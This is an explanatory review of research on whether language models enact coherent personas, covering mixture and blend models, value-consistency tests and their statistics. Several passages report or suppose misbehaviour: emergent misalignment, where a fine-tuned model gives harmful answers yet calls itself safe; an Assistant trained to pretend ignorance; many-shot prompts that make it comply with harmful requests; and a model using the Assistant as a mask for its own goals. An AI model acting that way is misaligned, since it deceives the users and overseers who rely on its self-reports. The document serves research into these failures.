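# Incoherent and Blended Character Traits in Language Models

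## What a persona is and what counts as incoherence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a document. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most of them seem to have a particular personality that is polite, well informed and eager to help. Many researchers think this is because a model learns many characters from human writing and plays one of them as the assistant. They usually call such a character a "persona". If this explanation is right, a developer who understands the character can predict how the assistant will behave in untested situations, but only if the character's traits are consistent with one another.

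A model's behavior sometimes doesn't seem to match how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) further trained a chat model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, but when asked whether it more closely resembled a description of a safe AI system or a harmful one, it picked the safe one every time. One character may be doing both things, there may be two characters, or "character" may be the wrong word for what the model has.

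### How a text predictor comes to represent characters

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens w₁ … wₙ, a model assigns a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because sampling involves chance, the same question can get different answers.

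The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. In pretraining, the aim is for the model to predict a vast collection of human text as accurately as possible. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how two steps turn it into a rough chat assistant. First, the developer sets up a system in which the user and the model take turns adding text. Second, the developer puts at the top a short description of the part the model is to play, with some sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever a person who fits that description would reply.

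Commercial developers then post-train the model, feeding it dialogues and adjusting its weights again so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific body of data. Post-training consists largely of fine-tuning, but researchers also fine-tune finished chat models to see what changes, which is how Weckauff and her co-authors got their puzzling result.

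The idea of a character applies to language models because text has authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained only to predict the next word comes to represent, roughly and partially, the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but if a sentence begins by offering the best evidence that they are, a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believed this would believe.

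Andreas tried the idea out on a toy encyclopedia. Each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author, and there are three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe the propositions in a set A, B-type authors believe those in a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the propositions contradict each other. So each article i first draws a set of beliefs,

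Pᵢ ~ Uniform{A, B, A ∪ B},

and then draws its propositions from Pᵢ. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without any information about who wrote which. Of the articles that the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. A simple linear classifier could read the type of author off the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

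The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs. Two of its articles may flatly contradict each other even though each is internally consistent. An O-type article can also contradict itself when the network is working well, because O-type authors contradict themselves. A contradiction in a model's output may therefore come from accurately imitating an incoherent author or from poorly imitating a coherent one, and the output alone may not show which. A toy setup with three types of author is much simpler than the internet, and Andreas granted that real models infer their authors much less cleanly.

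### From simulators to the persona selection model

On the simple view, a model of this kind role-plays the one character that its opening prompt describes. Shanahan and his co-authors found this view useful but a little misleading, since it suggests an actor who has studied the part in advance. They also presented a second view, in which the model is a simulator and the characters are "simulacra", terms they credit to the pseudonymous writer janus (2022). On this view, the model maintains a probability distribution over the many characters consistent with the text so far, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

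Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat model to think of an object and tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the model generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. The model never settled on an object, and Shanahan and colleagues suggest that it doesn't settle on a character either. They add that a model could avoid the problem by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, which today's reasoning models have room to do. They take no position on whether the characters exist as explicit representations inside the network.

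If that account were complete, characters would be countless and short-lived, and it would be hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Later research suggests that some are more stable. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that observers can recognise when it recurs and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A trait is a single disposition, such as agreeableness or dishonesty, that one can measure across many answers. The Assistant is the persona that developers train a chat model to enact when it answers users.

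The separable-character picture is the view that a model's behaviour comes from a set of distinct, internally coherent personas. Beckmann and Butlin state a strong form of it as a hypothesis about the model's internal activity, in which the states that govern character fall into discrete regions with natural boundaries, and the model tends to settle into one region and stay there. A weaker form requires only that recognisable profiles recur, and allows some blending between them.

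*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the fullest recent account of this kind. It comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and credits the idea to Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others. According to the persona selection model (PSM), a language model learns during pretraining to simulate diverse personas based on the entities in its training data, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imaginary AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

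Put formally, pretraining produces a distribution over personas, and within it sit various hypotheses about the Assistant. It might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training episode, which pairs an input x with an output y, then acts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would respond to x with y gain weight and the others lose it. For a hypothesis h, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h).

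Invented figures can illustrate how quickly training might change the model's view of the Assistant. Suppose the model starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning and would put a security hole in a user's code 1% of the time, and 1% confident that it is malicious and would do so 90% of the time. One training example with a security hole raises the probability of the malicious Assistant to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. A malicious character would also do harm outside programming, which is how PSM explains emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Marks and his co-authors consider the claim that fine-tuning literally amounts to this calculation somewhat too strong for the evidence.

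Under PSM, post-training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, which the text of a conversation can shift further. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly does not claim that there is one consistent Assistant. A prompt with many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests may get it to comply with the next one, because the examples are overwhelming evidence about what sort of Assistant it is. PSM also does not claim that a model always stays in character or plays the part well, and the paper attributes some contradictions to errors in how the model portrays the persona.

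Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and say they are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the model is a neutral engine that runs a simulation, and all the goal-directed behaviour belongs to the persona inside it. At the other, the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training may make future systems less persona-like.

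These concessions are reasonable, but they let PSM explain almost any inconsistency after the fact by appealing to a distribution over characters and imperfect portrayal of them. Weckauff and colleagues observe that PSM does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning, or whether that persona can fully explain what the model does. An incoherent model therefore does not by itself refute PSM. It is a bigger problem for the separable-character picture, especially in its strong form, though how big depends a good deal on what "incoherent" means.

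### Contradiction, rarity and missing motives

Some combinations are incoherent because they contradict each other. Andreas quotes a passage from a 2022 model in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but she had always made it for them when they were a child. A reader can find this kind of contradiction by comparing two statements about the same thing at the same point in time, without surveying people.

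However, values and traits contradict each other outright less often than one might expect. Someone who cares about both free speech and public order will sometimes have to choose between them, and may favour speech in one case and order in another without contradiction. Traits also come in degrees and depend on the situation, so a person can be scrupulous about money and still lie about their age.

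Other combinations of traits are unusual but not incoherent. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, define an "incongruous persona" as one with a trait that makes its other traits less likely in human survey data, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Any particular mismatch may be uncommon, but many people have at least one. In the Pew Research Center survey data that they analysed, 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the opposite side.

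Liu and colleagues had seven models write statements in the voice of assigned personas, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each statement took the assigned stance. For political personas, the success rate averaged 92.5% when the stance was typical of the group and 75.9% when it was not, and the models sometimes fell back on the stereotype. Those models are old now, and the size of the gap may be a poor guide to current ones. But a test that lowers a model's score whenever its traits depart from the usual human correlations would give the highest scores to stereotyped personas.

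Some combinations of traits contain no contradiction but are still puzzling, because no motive, history or set of circumstances makes sense of them together. This is probably closest to what readers mean when they complain that a character in a novel does not work. It is also the hardest kind of incoherence to establish, because people are so good at inventing explanations. *Combining Social Concepts* (Kunda, Miller and Claire, 1990) reports four studies of how people combine descriptions with conflicting implications, such as "Harvard-educated" and "carpenter". Participants used causal reasoning to connect the descriptions, and this seemed most pervasive when the combination was most surprising. They also gave people who fitted both descriptions attributes that they had not given to either group alone. A reader might similarly suppose that a Harvard-educated carpenter left a law firm because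 she wanted to work with her hands. Whether a judge finds a model's profile intelligible may therefore depend on how hard the judge tried to supply a missing motive.

These standards can lead to very different conclusions, as they do for the model that gives harmful answers but identifies with the safe system. Its self-description conflicts with its conduct, but so does a liar's, and liars are not rare or hard to understand. Whether this model is best described as a liar depends on what else it does.

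### Where researchers look for incoherence

One way to test for incoherence is to rephrase a question about values, translate it, or turn a multiple-choice item into an essay prompt, and then compare the model's answers. If the model is enacting one settled character, the answers should differ little. Another way is to measure many traits in the same model and ask whether a single person could have them all. Mistaking a rare combination of traits for an incoherent one does the most harm in this second approach.

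Within a single conversation, a model may contradict what it wrote two lines earlier or gradually shift from one character to another. These are clearer cases of incoherence than a disagreement between two separate conversations, where sampling may have produced two different characters. Researchers also compare a model's answers to ordinary requests with its reports about what kind of system it is.

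Model merging combines the weights of several separately fine-tuned models into one model without further training. It has no human counterpart. If one of the original models was agreeable and another dishonest, the merged model might behave like one of them, behave like each on different occasions, or show in every answer a mixture of both traits that matches no author in the training data.

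## What each explanation of incoherence predicts

Suppose a chat model defends honesty at any cost in one conversation and recommends a convenient lie in another. There are at least four explanations for this. The model may have noisy access to one well-defined persona, which it identifies or expresses imperfectly. It may contain a mixture of personas, each with some probability, and enact one of them for a conversation or an answer. It may have a blend, a single profile that combines several personas or lies between them, and express the whole profile at once. Or it may have separate dispositions, each learned independently, with no character that ties them together.

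The separable-character picture is compatible with noisy access, since the persona itself remains coherent. It is also compatible with a mixture if each persona in it is coherent. A blend contradicts the strong form of the picture, in which a model settles into one region of character and stays there, but the weaker form allows some blending. Some blends are also personas in their own right. For example, the O-type authors in Andreas's toy encyclopedia held the beliefs of both other types, and the network correctly learned them as a third type. Separate dispositions would refute both forms of the picture.

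### Choosing the wrong persona and playing the right one badly

Noisy access covers two different failures, which Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, separate with a formula. Given a task x and a written persona description p, the model arrives at some persona state z and then produces a complete response τ:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz.

The term q describes persona selection and P describes persona realization. Zhang and colleagues' test case is an "accountable professional" who, among other things, asks for clarification when a request leaves out something essential. A model that answers such a request straight away has probably failed at selection. If it asks about an unimportant detail instead, it has failed at realization. When they gave a model the same description of this professional across many tasks, the description helped on some, made little difference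 on others and hurt performance on several.

Their framework only partly matches noisy access. They measure both failures against the response that would score best on the task, so a model that plays its character faithfully could still score badly. Their z is also continuous, so the formula does not assume a list of distinct characters.

The distinction is still useful because the two failures produce different patterns of answers. Suppose a persona would always answer yes to each of two questions. If the model slips on 10% of answers, independently, it answers yes to both questions 81% of the time, no to both 1% of the time, and gives one of each 18% of the time. If it instead picks the wrong persona in 10% of conversations, and that persona always answers no, it answers yes to both 90% of the time, no to both 10% of the time, and never gives one of each. In both cases, each question taken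 separately gets a yes 90% of the time.

A model that sometimes picks the wrong persona is in effect a mixture with most of its weight on one character. The noisy access explanation adds that one persona is the right one, so errors should become rarer as prompts get clearer and models get better. A mixture need not involve any error, since a model given two lines of text that several authors could have written should spread its weight over those authors.

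### The mixture formula

A mixture gives the next answer y a probability of

p(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(y | x),

where x is the conversation so far, pₖ(y | x) is the probability that persona k would give that answer, and wₖ(x) is the weight on persona k. The weights add up to one. *PICLe* (2024) describes a language model's output this way and uses the description to choose example answers that raise the weight of a desired persona. In *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025), the weights depend on how similar the input is to each persona's written description. That system imitates the varied responses of a human population, so even if it does this well, it is not evidence that a single chat model works the same way inside.

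Since the weights depend on x, a model can be inconsistent across topics while every persona in it is consistent. In an example from an appendix to *The persona selection model*, a model has learned two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a dishonest Alice who pretends not to know, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no persona lies. A tester could try to tell these apart by asking about the Olympics and then about an unrelated event of 2023. A dishonest Alice would answer the second question, but Bob, if he is still speaking, could not.

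### Two questions and two personas

A small example shows what a tester can and cannot learn from a model's answers. Personas A and B have equal weight. A answers yes to each of two questions with probability 0.9, and B with probability 0.1. If the model draws one persona for the whole conversation, the probability of two yeses is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

Two noes are as likely as two yeses, and each mixed pair has probability 0.09. The model might instead draw a new persona for each answer, or it might have a single character who says yes half the time.

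| | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One persona per conversation | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| New persona for each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One character at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In all three cases, the model answers yes to each question 50% of the time. If a tester asks the two questions in separate conversations, each answer comes from a separate draw, so even the first case produces 0.25 in every cell. The tester therefore cannot distinguish the three cases this way, however many times they repeat the questions.

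Repeatedly asking one yes/no question in fresh conversations has the same weakness. Weckauff and colleagues found that every model they tested looked more harmful when judged by the worst of ten answers to each question than by a single answer. A model that enacts a malicious persona in one conversation out of five would show this effect, and so would a model with one erratic character who does harm a fifth of the time. Both would give at least one harmful answer in ten tries about 89% of the time.

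### How the weights move during a conversation

A language model does not have to pick a persona and remember it in order to behave as though it had. Each answer joins the text that the model reads next and can shift the weights by Bayes' rule, much as a training example does under PSM. The new weight on persona k after an answer y is

wₖ(x, y) = wₖ(x) pₖ(y | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ(x) pⱼ(y | x).

In the example, one yes raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a second yes is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the chance of two yeses is again 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, the same as if the model had drawn one persona at the start. After two yeses, A's weight is almost 0.99. If the model's own answers don't change the weights, each pair of answers again has probability 0.25. So a model that never settles on an object in twenty questions can still have a consistent character, as long as it treats what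 it has already written as evidence.

There is good evidence that something like this updating happens. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They began each conversation with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant said whether it agreed with various statements, always answering as a particular persona would. The five personas were a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new statement as that persona would.

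The probability rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues modelled this by writing the persona's weight w after N examples as

log(w / (1 − w)) = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b reflects how plausible the persona was initially, and γ reflects how much evidence the examples provide. If α were zero, each example would add the same amount, as in the simple calculation above. With α between zero and one, later examples add less than earlier ones. The persona becomes the more likely of the two options once N passes (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), so a few extra examples near that point can change the language model's behaviour abruptly. On held-out data, the full model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas.

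The fit is impressive, and repetition of the word "yes" cannot explain it, because half the statements called for a "no". But it is weaker evidence for a mixture than it may seem. The formula only compares one persona with everything else, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts. They also supplied the earlier answers themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a model's own first answer commits it to a character. My main reservation is that a single trait that grew steadily stronger could produce the same S-shaped curve.

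 To tell the two apart, a tester would have to show that several traits switch together.

### What else separates the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts when a tester asks different questions in fresh conversations, asks several questions in one conversation, repeats a question that has graded answers, or trains the model on one trait.

| | Fresh conversations | One conversation | Repeated graded question | Training on one trait |
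|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy access | Answers centre on one profile | Scattered slips, or one wrong character throughout | One cluster with stray answers | Related traits move too |
| Mixture | The profile differs between conversations | Early answers predict later ones | Several clusters | The favoured persona's traits rise together |
| Blend | The same in-between profile each time | In-between throughout | One cluster in the middle | Related traits move by degrees |
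| Separate dispositions | Each trait has its own level | One trait says little about another | Any shape | Other traits stay put |

These predictions are for clean cases, and real results are often harder to classify. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by telling them to adopt one personality and then, later in the same conversation, a different one. The new personality took hold, but usually more weakly than if it had been the only one. On a questionnaire that scores traits from 1 to 5, a model told from the start to be low in openness scored 1.0, while a model switched to low openness mid-conversation scored 2.3. The gap was much smaller for low agreeableness, with scores of 2.0 and 2.3.

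The lingering effect could be explained by a blend of the old and new personalities, or by a mixture in which the old persona kept some of its weight. An average score can't distinguish the two, because 2.3 can come from answers of 2 and 3 or from about two answers of 1 for every answer of 5. A tester would need the answers to individual items, preferably with many repetitions of each.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more variable answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. They also chose extreme ratings more often. The paper attributes this to damage to the representations a model uses to tell personas apart and enact them, which is closer to noisy access than to a mixture. Clusters of answers at both ends of a scale might therefore not come from two opposed characters. A tester who wants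 to infer a mixture from clusters should check that the answers in each cluster share a character, and not just a preference for the ends of the scale.

The best test of whether a model's traits are separate dispositions is to train it on one trait and see whether others change. PSM predicts that they will, because a person who has one trait is more likely to have the others. In the discussion below *The persona selection model*, a commenter describes a model trained on documents about an AI assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. Training the model further only on liking the beach also makes it more likely to say it likes football and Renaissance art. Liking the beach doesn't imply liking Renaissance art, so this would be hard to explain if the traits were separate dispositions.

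The commenter then suggests adding a second assistant, Sam, who likes the beach, basketball and Dutch Golden Age art. This version could also distinguish a mixture from a blend. If John starts with a weight of 0.75 and Sam with 0.25, training the model to like the beach leaves their relative weights unchanged, because that trait fits both equally well. A model that plays one of them per conversation should choose football and Renaissance art 75% of the time, and basketball and Dutch art 25% of the time. It should almost never combine football with Dutch art. A model that had merged the two characters, and chose sport and art independently at the same overall rates, would produce that combination in about 19% of conversations.

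Emergent misalignment shows that traits do not always change independently, though they may still be partly independent. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some of their training data strengthened the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind the model's self-description, and found that the two had nearly unrelated directions in the model's activations.

### When a dial looks like two characters

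If a tester asks many questions in each conversation and finds that the answers are correlated, the correlations could come from distinct characters in the model or from a single trait that varies in strength between conversations.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with questionnaires. A latent class model assumes that people fall into a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. A factor model assumes that people differ by degree along one or more continuous scales. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (*Psychometrika*, 2011) compares factor models with latent profile models, which are latent class models for numerical answers. It calls it well known that the two imply equivalent decompositions of the covariances, which measure how pairs of answers vary together.

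Two different explanations of incoherence can predict nearly the same answers when each conversation contains only a few yes/no questions. In the first, each conversation is equally likely to get persona A, who says yes to any question with probability 0.789, or persona B, who says yes with probability 0.211. In the second, there is one character, whose probability of saying yes is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each conversation. Both predict a yes half the time overall. For any two questions, both predict two yeses a third of the time, two noes a third of the time, and each mixed pair a sixth of the time. Both also predict three yeses to three questions 25% of the time. The predictions first differ at four questions, where the chance of four yeses is 19.4% with two personas and 20% with one character.

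With twenty questions, the dial makes every total from 0 to 20 yeses equally likely, so 4.8% of conversations have exactly ten. The two personas produce totals that cluster around 4 and 16, so only 0.3% of conversations have exactly ten. The tester therefore needs to look at the whole distribution as well as the means and covariances.

According to the *Psychometrika* paper, if the data come from one normally distributed factor, a two-class model with normally distributed answers in each class, fitted to the full distribution of answers, underestimates the covariances but not the variances. Comparing how well the two models fit the full data can therefore help to decide between them. But a dial that nearly always landed close to 0.8 or 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from two personas, and it is not clear that the distinction would matter much.

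### When the picture could fail

A mixture with enough personas can fit any set of answers. Kargas, Sidiropoulos and Fu (2017), in *Tensors, Learning, and 'Kolmogorov Extension' for Finite-alphabet Random Vectors*, prove that a latent class model can reproduce any joint distribution of discrete answers exactly. For N yes/no questions it needs at most 2^(N−1) classes, or 512 for ten questions. One way to do this with ten questions is to create a persona for each possible pattern of answers to the first nine, then give each persona the right probability of answering yes to the tenth.

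The same can be done with the two-question example. Persona C always says yes to the first question and says yes to the second with probability 0.82. Persona D always says no to the first and says yes to the second with probability 0.18. With equal weights, C and D give the four combinations of answers probabilities of 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, the same as A and B. The answers therefore fit two quite different pairs of personas equally well.

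More questions help, as long as the number of personas stays small. Under a standard condition that Kargas and colleagues cite, three yes/no questions are generally enough to determine two personas uniquely. But three questions yield seven independent proportions, and a two-persona model has seven adjustable numbers, so no data are left to test it. Four questions yield fifteen proportions against nine adjustable numbers, so the model can fail to fit the data. These counts assume that answers to different questions are independent within a persona. Answers to two questions about lying may be linked even within one persona, and an analysis that ignores the link may identify a persona that doesn't exist.

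Supporters of the separable-character picture can also explain results too easily without any statistics. Another commenter on *The persona selection model* argued that PSM could have been used to explain the opposite of emergent misalignment. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so PSM would also have seemed successful if models trained on such code had stayed well-behaved. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful. The author also cited a model that was trained on archaic bird names and began to answer as though it were the nineteenth century, and said the opposite result would have been hard to explain. The commenter agreed that the bird example was harder to reinterpret, but still wanted predictions recorded before the results were known.

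That demand seems reasonable and can be met. The personas have to be few, and each has to keep roughly the same answer probabilities from one test to the next. Researchers also have to identify them from something other than the answers they are supposed to explain. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) follows this procedure to predict how human users will answer questions. It starts with a fixed dictionary of personas, treats a new user as one of them, and updates the probability of each persona after every answer. A test of a chat model could take its personas from training documents, like those about John and Sam, from the model's answers when a prompt explicitly assigns it a role, or from patterns in its activations.

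If the model enacts either A or B for a whole conversation, researchers who fixed A and B in this way and asked both questions in the same conversation should see mixed pairs about 18% of the time. A rate near 50% would rule out that explanation, but the model could still be drawing A or B anew for each answer. To test this, the researchers would have to examine longer answers. An essay by a model that had drawn A should read like A throughout, while an essay by a blended character should combine A and B within the same few paragraphs.

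## Asking the same value question in different words

A model with one settled persona should have high value consistency, meaning that its answers stay similar when a tester rewords a value question, translates it or changes its format. Researchers disagree widely about how consistent models are. Some find stable values that are more coherent in larger models, while others find that trivial changes to the prompt can change the answers substantially. They tested different models, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions they asked and how they scored the answers.

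### Writing and checking the questions

A tester might start with "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and write several versions that mean the same thing, but it is easy to change the meaning by accident. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, had GPT-4 write paraphrases and then read all the English ones themselves. They removed three of 657 on controversial topics. In one case, a version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and another asked whether doing so was the government's responsibility. A person could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

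Larger studies automate some of this checking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. They then used one language model to check that both versions asked for the same information, and a second to check that each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks 92–98% of the time.

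The tester then varies things other than the wording, such as the language, the order and labels of the options, and whether the model picks an option or writes an essay. Some models favour an option because of its position. Moore and colleagues found this bias in most of the smaller models they tried, so a careful tester asks every question in both orders.

The tester also repeats each version many times, because sampling alone can change an answer. The tester then asks people the same questions, since their answers depend on wording too.

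### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a tester asks two models whether they support a proposal, using four paraphrases of the question many times each. One model is sensitive to wording and expresses support in 90% of its answers to three of the paraphrases and 10% of its answers to the fourth. The other is undecided and expresses support 70% of the time whatever the wording. Both express support 70% of the time overall, so a tester who pools each model's answers cannot tell the two apart.

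Count support as 1 and opposition as 0, and let pᵢ be the support rate for paraphrase i and p̄ the average rate. The total variance splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part comes from wording and the second from sampling.

| | Support rates | Mean | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
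| Wording-sensitive model | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Undecided model | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The wording-sensitive model may have one persona that the fourth paraphrase fails to elicit, or a mixture of personas whose weights depend on the prompt. The undecided model may have one ambivalent character, or a mixture in which supportive personas make up 70% of the weight, and we can't tell which from answers in separate conversations.

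The split is accurate only if the model answers each paraphrase enough times. With five answers per paraphrase, the undecided model's observed rates would differ by chance, and about 0.03 of its variance would appear to come from wording. Many researchers avoid sampling by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. But the undecided model would then express support every time and look perfectly consistent, while a model with support rates of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 would seem to reverse its position on the fourth paraphrase.

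The simplest measure of consistency is the flip rate, the share of questions on which a change of wording or format reverses the verdict. Moore and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average M, this is

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another. They found the central set of probabilities that diverged least from a model's answers to all the versions, and then averaged the distances from it. A score of 0 means that the versions got identical probabilities. With two options the maximum is about 0.46, for a model that swings between certain support and certain opposition. That maximum fits the square root of D in natural logarithms, and on the same basis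 the wording-sensitive model would score about 0.23 and the undecided model 0.

### The 2024 baseline

Moore and colleagues built a set of more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, counting translations. They compared models' answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They also recruited 165 people to answer questions in English on controversial American topics, 81 for the paraphrases and 84 for the related questions.

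The models with at least 34 billion weights were about as consistent as the people, or more so. On related questions, the average inconsistency score was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since someone may think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal.

The comparison probably makes the models look too consistent relative to people. Moore and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, but each person gave only one answer per question. The undecided model would score as perfectly consistent, while a person with the same tendencies who answered four paraphrases independently would give the same answer to all four only about 25% of the time. However, people could remember their earlier answers and try to match them, which would make them look more consistent.

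Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving or national parks, than on controversial ones. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Agreement on uncontroversial topics is weak evidence that a model has one character, because almost any persona would praise national parks. Controversial topics are a better test, since a change of persona would change the answer. But people were also less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights, so a model that shows the same pattern could have a single, ambivalent character.

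Base models were generally more consistent than the chat models made from them, and their consistency varied less. Llama 3's base model had an average inconsistency score of 0.12 on related questions, compared with 0.19 for the chat version. The reported results conflict on whether Llama 3 also follows this pattern for paraphrases. Base models may be more consistent because they spread their probability over many possible authors and give similar, middling probabilities each time, as the undecided model does. This is likelier than a model having a more settled character before its developers trained it to have one. A low inconsistency score is therefore compatible with a broad mixture of personas.

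### Forced answers and essays

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a much less favourable view. The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. When the researchers gave ten models the options without insisting on a choice, all ten often failed to pick one, usually explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. They then added an instruction to choose "or I will lose my job", and tried ten wordings of the question on GPT-3.5 and a small model from Mistral.

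GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and the Mistral model on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". These are old models, and the measure is strict, since one differing answer out of ten counts as a contradiction. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of departing from the model's usual position, about 40% of propositions would count as contradictions. Moore's averages would make the same behaviour look fairly stable.

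Changing the format had a more systematic effect. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for the Mistral model, the majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in writing. No proposition changed the other way, as some would have if the shifts were random errors. The format may encourage disagreement, or a request for a personal blog post may lead the model to write as an opinionated blogger instead of as the Assistant. Because some answers held under every wording and others did not, Röttger and colleagues placed the models somewhere between a single stable persona and an endless superposition of characters.

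Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of the text of the option. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers to the same survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is not an especially demanding comparison, because national averages leave out most of the disagreement among individuals.

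In a second experiment, models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Their preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale, the role the prompt assigned, and especially whether they had to give reasons first. Some of these changes go beyond wording, since a hiring manager and a career coach may reasonably want different things from a letter, and reasoning before answering can lead to a different judgment.

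### Coherent preferences from forced choices

At about the same time, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that language models had value systems that grew more coherent with scale. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which the model preferred. The list ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They put each pair in both orders, combined the answers into a probability, and fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values an outcome. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

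P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version also correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings and different option labels.

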